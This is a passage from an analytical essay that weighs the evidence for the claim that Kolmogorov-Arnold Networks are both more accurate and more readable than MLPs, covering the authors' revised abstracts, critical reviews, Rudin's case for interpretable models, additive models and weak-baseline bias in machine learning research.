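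A user test would give trained networks to people who did not know the target formula, and ask them to write it down, predict the output for a new input, or find a planted mistake. Other participants would get an MLP with importance scores, or a formula from PySR. The outcome might depend heavily on who took part. *KAN 2.0* lets users save a network, test competing guesses on copies of it and return to an earlier version. On the relativistic mass problem, removing γ left a test RMSE of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, while removing β left 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the user could see that γ was the variable to keep. But the user had to know enough physics to supply γ as an input.

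## What a claim to be both accurate and readable has to show

A user test of that kind would show whether people can read KANs, but the joint claim needs more than that. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The KAN predicts at least as well as a well-tuned rival on the same budget.
2. A person can read the KAN, and the reading is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.
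3. The accuracy and the readability belong to the same trained network.
4. Both hold on problems where someone wants a readable model.

Most of the evidence on KANs bears on only one of these.

| Evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at equal parameters or FLOPs | accuracy | whether anyone could read the winning network |
| The approximation theorem | accuracy, for targets with a smooth KAN representation | whether training finds the accurate splines |
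| Proofs that MLPs can represent the same functions | accuracy | which network trains better |
| The knot and localization formulas | readability | whether a reader who did not know the answer would find it |
| Formula extraction on benchmark equations | faithfulness of the reading | how often the exact formula comes out |
| S2KAN, with errors and nameable curves for the same networks | one network having both properties | how it compares with a well-tuned MLP |
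| Concrete strength and other measured data | the kind of task | whether the reading is right, since nobody knows the true formula |

The same network has to be both accurate and readable, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In the knot study, for example, one network scored 81.6%, but the formulas came from others. Replacing a network's curves with named functions also creates a new model, so researchers have to measure the new model's error.

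In one respect, a KAN is easier to read faithfully than an MLP, because the plot of an edge function shows exactly what that connection computes. Readers introduce errors when they simplify, by ignoring faint connections or deciding that a curve is a logarithm. In the knot network, 14 of the 17 inputs looked unimportant, but a new network trained without them was 3.4 percentage points less accurate, so "the signature depends on three quantities" is a good but incomplete summary of the original network.

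### How the authors reworded the claim

In their first abstract, from April 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs "outperform MLPs in terms of accuracy and interpretability", without limiting the claim to particular tasks. They added that "much smaller" KANs could match or beat "much larger" MLPs at fitting data and solving differential equations. They also suggested that KANs could improve today's deep learning models, which rely heavily on MLPs.

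The paper closed with a decision chart titled "Should I use KANs or MLPs?" It recommended MLPs when training has to be fast, because KANs were usually ten times slower with the same number of parameters. In other cases, KANs "should be comparable or better". Liu and colleagues saw the slowness as an engineering problem and admitted that they had not tried hard to solve it. Their advice did not depend on the size of the problem or the type of data. Someone with plenty of time to train an image classifier would therefore have chosen a KAN, but *KAN or MLP* later found that MLPs did better on all eight of its image datasets.

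Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that the "100 times more accurate" figure might be unfair to MLPs because it came from a differential equation whose solution can be written as a formula. They also left open whether KANs' fast scaling would carry over to harder tasks such as language modelling.

The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In the abstract in its online listing, Liu and colleagues limit the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". They now call the KANs "smaller" rather than "much smaller" and the MLPs "larger" rather than "much larger", and they compare the two only on function fitting. They also mention "the slow training of KANs" and call for research to make it more efficient.

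The abstract changed again in the published paper, where it begins with the difficulty of interpreting MLPs and comes to accuracy only near the end. Liu and colleagues also moved the main section on interpretability ahead of the one on accuracy. They concede that training KANs "could be slower" and call the small scale of their examples the major limitation of the work. They warn that the scaling law rests on a strong assumption and should not be expected in every application. They add that the result on the differential equation is not "an immediate real-world improvement". It depended on grid extension and the LBFGS training method, whereas people usually train such networks with Adam, a simpler method. The discussion no longer includes the decision chart.

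These changes make the accuracy claim easier to defend, because KANs have done best at fitting functions. They also mean that the joint claim applies to fewer tasks. But none of the abstracts states that the same networks are both accurate and readable.

Ziming Liu, the first author, went further in a note to users in the project's code repository, a copy of which is in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*. Liu wrote that the design and the code were made with mathematics and physics examples in mind, "which are quite small scale!", and called the response "unwarranted attention". He told machine learning users not to expect KANs to work without tuning, and said that KANs and MLPs "cannot replace each other". The introduction at the top of the same page still has the 2024 claim that KANs are better than MLPs, "sometimes much better!", in both accuracy and interpretability.

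### How readers received it

Liu wrote that the most common question was whether KANs would be the basis of next-generation large language models, and reported having no good intuition about the answer. Liu added that accuracy and interpretability can both mean something different for a language model than in science. A physicist may need a formula accurate to many decimal places, but it is unclear whether a language model needs that precision.

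The day after the paper's release, a member of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a frequent topic, posted a link to it. One reader worried that a better kind of network would speed up progress in AI, and asked whether the paper was a "massive exfohazard", meaning information that becomes dangerous when it spreads, and whether the researchers should have published it. Another guessed that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, would consider an architecture that was both more powerful and more interpretable a net benefit. That defence requires KANs to be both more accurate and more interpretable in large AI systems, and the paper had no evidence about those. A third reader replied that the paper was hype and had not shown that KANs could replace MLPs.

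One reader in the same discussion objected that the "faster scaling laws" were faster per parameter, and that a KAN parameter seemed to involve more computation than an MLP parameter. The paper did not compare FLOPs, but later benchmarks confirmed the objection. The reader also suggested that chips designed for splines might change the comparison, since today's chips favour the matrix arithmetic of MLPs.

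By September 2025, sceptics had put their case in a long review, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: A Critical Assessment of Claims, Performance, and Practical Viability* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2025). It draws mainly on other people's experiments, especially those in *KAN or MLP*, and concludes that KANs beat MLPs "only in symbolic regression tasks" and consistently do worse in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. It puts the extra training time at 1.36 to 100 times that of an MLP. The review is right that many early comparisons were unfair and that KANs do poorly on images, but several of its claims go beyond the evidence.

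The word "only" conflicts with their own summary, which rates KANs "good" on medical imaging and reports moderate success on short time series. They also cite the tabular benchmark by Poeta and colleagues, in which KANs were ahead on eight of nine datasets. "Symbolic regression" is also a misleading name for the area where KANs won, because in *KAN or MLP* the networks had to predict the values of known formulas, not find the formulas. On GEOBENCH, which does test symbolic regression, KANs came second to last.

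Some of Hou and colleagues' theoretical objections are also too strong. They write that the claim to beat the curse of dimensionality lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation. The approximation theorem has a proof, but it applies only to targets with a smooth KAN representation. They also argue that a grid of splines over d inputs needs a number of parameters proportional to G^d. This is true of splines over several inputs at once, but a KAN uses only splines of one variable. They attribute the poor results on images to smooth splines suppressing fine detail, but Wang and colleagues found that KANs learn rapid variation more readily than MLPs do.

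The review is less critical of KANs' readability than its title suggests. It describes their "mathematical transparency" as irreplaceable in fields such as medical diagnosis, and argues that experts can check each learned function because it has an explicit form. But an MLP also has an explicit form. An engineer could plot every active curve in the ordinary KAN for concrete strength, but there are 448 of them. The review questions the accuracy of KANs but largely assumes their readability, which researchers had tested far less.

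### Readable models that already exist

The joint claim is impressive only if readable models are usually less accurate, which Cynthia Rudin disputes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin distinguishes between explaining a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, and building a model that is interpretable from the start. She argues that explanations added afterwards tend to perpetuate bad practice, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

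Liu and colleagues class their work on KANs with methods that make a network interpretable by design. A small pruned KAN fits that description if the user reads its actual curves. But if the user extracts a formula that only approximates a large KAN and keeps using the KAN to make predictions, the formula is an explanation of a black box.

In an August 2026 interview with Ella Scallan, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin argued that for many high-stakes problems, such as loan decisions, criminal risk prediction and much of healthcare, the data are too noisy to support a complicated model. Noise makes models hard to tell apart. If one model scores 70% on 1,000 test cases and another 71%, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Many different models are then about equally good, and some of them are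 likely to be simple. Rudin and co-workers have proved that, under quite general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

Parameter counts support the same conclusion. When least squares fits p coefficients to n examples, estimating them adds about σ²p/n to the average squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. An additive model with ten inputs and eight coefficients per curve has 80 coefficients, so with 1,000 examples, estimating them adds about 8% of the noise variance. A [10,5,1] KAN has 55 edge functions and 440 coefficients, which by the same rule would add 44%. To match the additive model's accuracy, the KAN would have to capture enough additional structure to lower the error by 36% of the noise variance. The rule is only a rough guide, because training a KAN is not a least-squares problem and penalties reduce the error that extra coefficients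 add.

If the data come directly from a formula, σ² is zero and this penalty disappears. KANs most clearly outperform MLPs on data of this kind, whereas Rudin's argument concerns noisy records about people. A KAN's advantage in fitting exp(sin(πx) + y²) is therefore little evidence of how it would perform on loan decisions, and Rudin's argument does not show that a simple model would be accurate enough for a physicist with almost noise-free data.

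Rudin also told Scallan about a case in which readability improved accuracy. Rudin was working on the maintenance of New York's power grid, and a black box trained on messy data, including cable records from the 1880s, produced repair suggestions that made no sense. Rudin then switched to very simple models and showed them to the engineers, who could find faults in both the models and the data. The simple models became more accurate than the black boxes had been. This is a single case, told by the person who ran the project, but it shows how people who know the subject can correct a readable model. Liu and colleagues hope for the same from KANs, and have illustrated it mostly with the hypothetical Alice.

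When many models are equally good, a person who reads one of them may learn something that is not true of the rest. Rudin points out that an input can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. This may have happened in the knot problem, where DeepMind's MLP depended most on μᵢ and the KAN on μᵣ, although both predicted the signature well. Rudin suggests examining the whole collection of good models to see which inputs matter in all of them.

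### Additive models as a rival

Generalised additive models are among the most established readable models. Liu and colleagues mention in their related work that KANs are connected to them, but suggest that the connection may be outside the paper's scope. The connection is very close. An additive model can pass the sum of its curves through one more function, which gives g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …). A KAN with a single middle node has the same form, but also learns g. The [17,1,14] knot network is an additive model of this type, with 14 output functions instead of one.

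Liu and colleagues compared how fast the errors of KANs and MLPs fall as the networks grow, using a set of invented functions that are also within reach of additive models. There are five:

- One, a Bessel function, has a single input.
- The logarithm of exp(sin(πx) + y²) is sin(πx) + y², a plain sum of curves. The 100-input example also becomes a plain sum.
- The product xy is one term with two inputs, which many additive models allow.
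- The last is exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))). Its logarithm is a sum of two such terms.

An additive model with two-input terms could therefore represent all five functions, if the user takes logarithms where they help. Liu and colleagues compared their KANs with MLPs on these functions, so their results do not show whether KANs would beat an additive model.

A KAN would still have advantages. It learns the outer curve from the data, so nobody has to think of taking a logarithm. It can also need fewer coefficients. With 100 grid intervals and cubic pieces, a two-input spline has 103 × 103 = 10,609 coefficients, so the last function would need 21,218 for its two terms. A [4,2,1,1] KAN has 11 edge functions and would need only 1,133. The two-input terms have to be plotted as surfaces, which are harder to read than curves, while the KAN would show the squares and sines separately.

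Additive models are a stronger rival on tabular data, where *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* found them competitive. Comparisons between KANs and MLPs also conflict most on this kind of data. Even if KANs clearly beat MLPs, that would not show that someone who wants a readable model should choose a KAN, because an additive model might be as accurate and easier to read.

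### Why such claims look stronger than they are

A weak baseline is a competing method that researchers have chosen or set up in a way that makes it perform worse than it could. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, they judged that 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline.

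One way to weaken a numerical solver as a baseline is to run it on a much finer grid than the problem needs. In two dimensions, a grid eight times finer in each direction has 64 times as many points, so the solver does at least 64 times as much work. A less precise neural network can then look much faster.

McGreivy and Hakim studied claims to beat standard solvers, whereas most KAN papers claim to beat MLPs, but the same problem can arise. In the knot study, Liu and colleagues compared their KAN with a far larger MLP, although an MLP with 204 parameters does slightly better than the KAN. Toledo and colleagues compared their KANs with small, untuned MLPs.

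The differential equation in the original KAN paper is closer to McGreivy and Hakim's subject. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on a smooth problem, defined on a square, that an ordinary solver can handle in seconds. According to the KAN repository, training KANs on differential equations can take hours to days on a single processor. Liu and colleagues did not claim to beat ordinary solvers, but a reader who sees "100 times more accurate" could easily assume that KANs are a good way to solve such equations.

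Critics can use weak baselines too, and we learn little from an unfair comparison, whichever network wins. *KAN or MLP*, for example, tested only narrow KANs in its main comparisons on images.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence of widespread reporting biases. These include outcome reporting bias, where researchers measure several things and report only those that came out well, and publication bias, where studies with disappointing results aren't published. Suppose 20 groups each compare a KAN with an equally good MLP. By chance, about ten will find the KAN ahead. If only those ten publish, the KAN will be ahead in every published comparison.

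Uneven tuning has a similar effect within a single study. Suppose two kinds of network are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If one gets 50 runs and the other gets ten, the best score from the 50 will be about 0.7 points higher on average. Most of the KANs' leads in Poeta and colleagues' study were much smaller than that, so a slight difference in tuning could account for them.

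An MLP is a weak baseline for readability, because almost any other model is easier to read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, advises that for high-stakes decisions people should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and observes that most do not even try. The same standard should apply to KANs. A strong test on the concrete data, for instance, would compare S2KAN's 61 curves with a formula from PySR, a well-tuned MLP and an additive model that has one curve for each of the 13 inputs. It would measure the error of the exact version of each model that the engineers were given to read.
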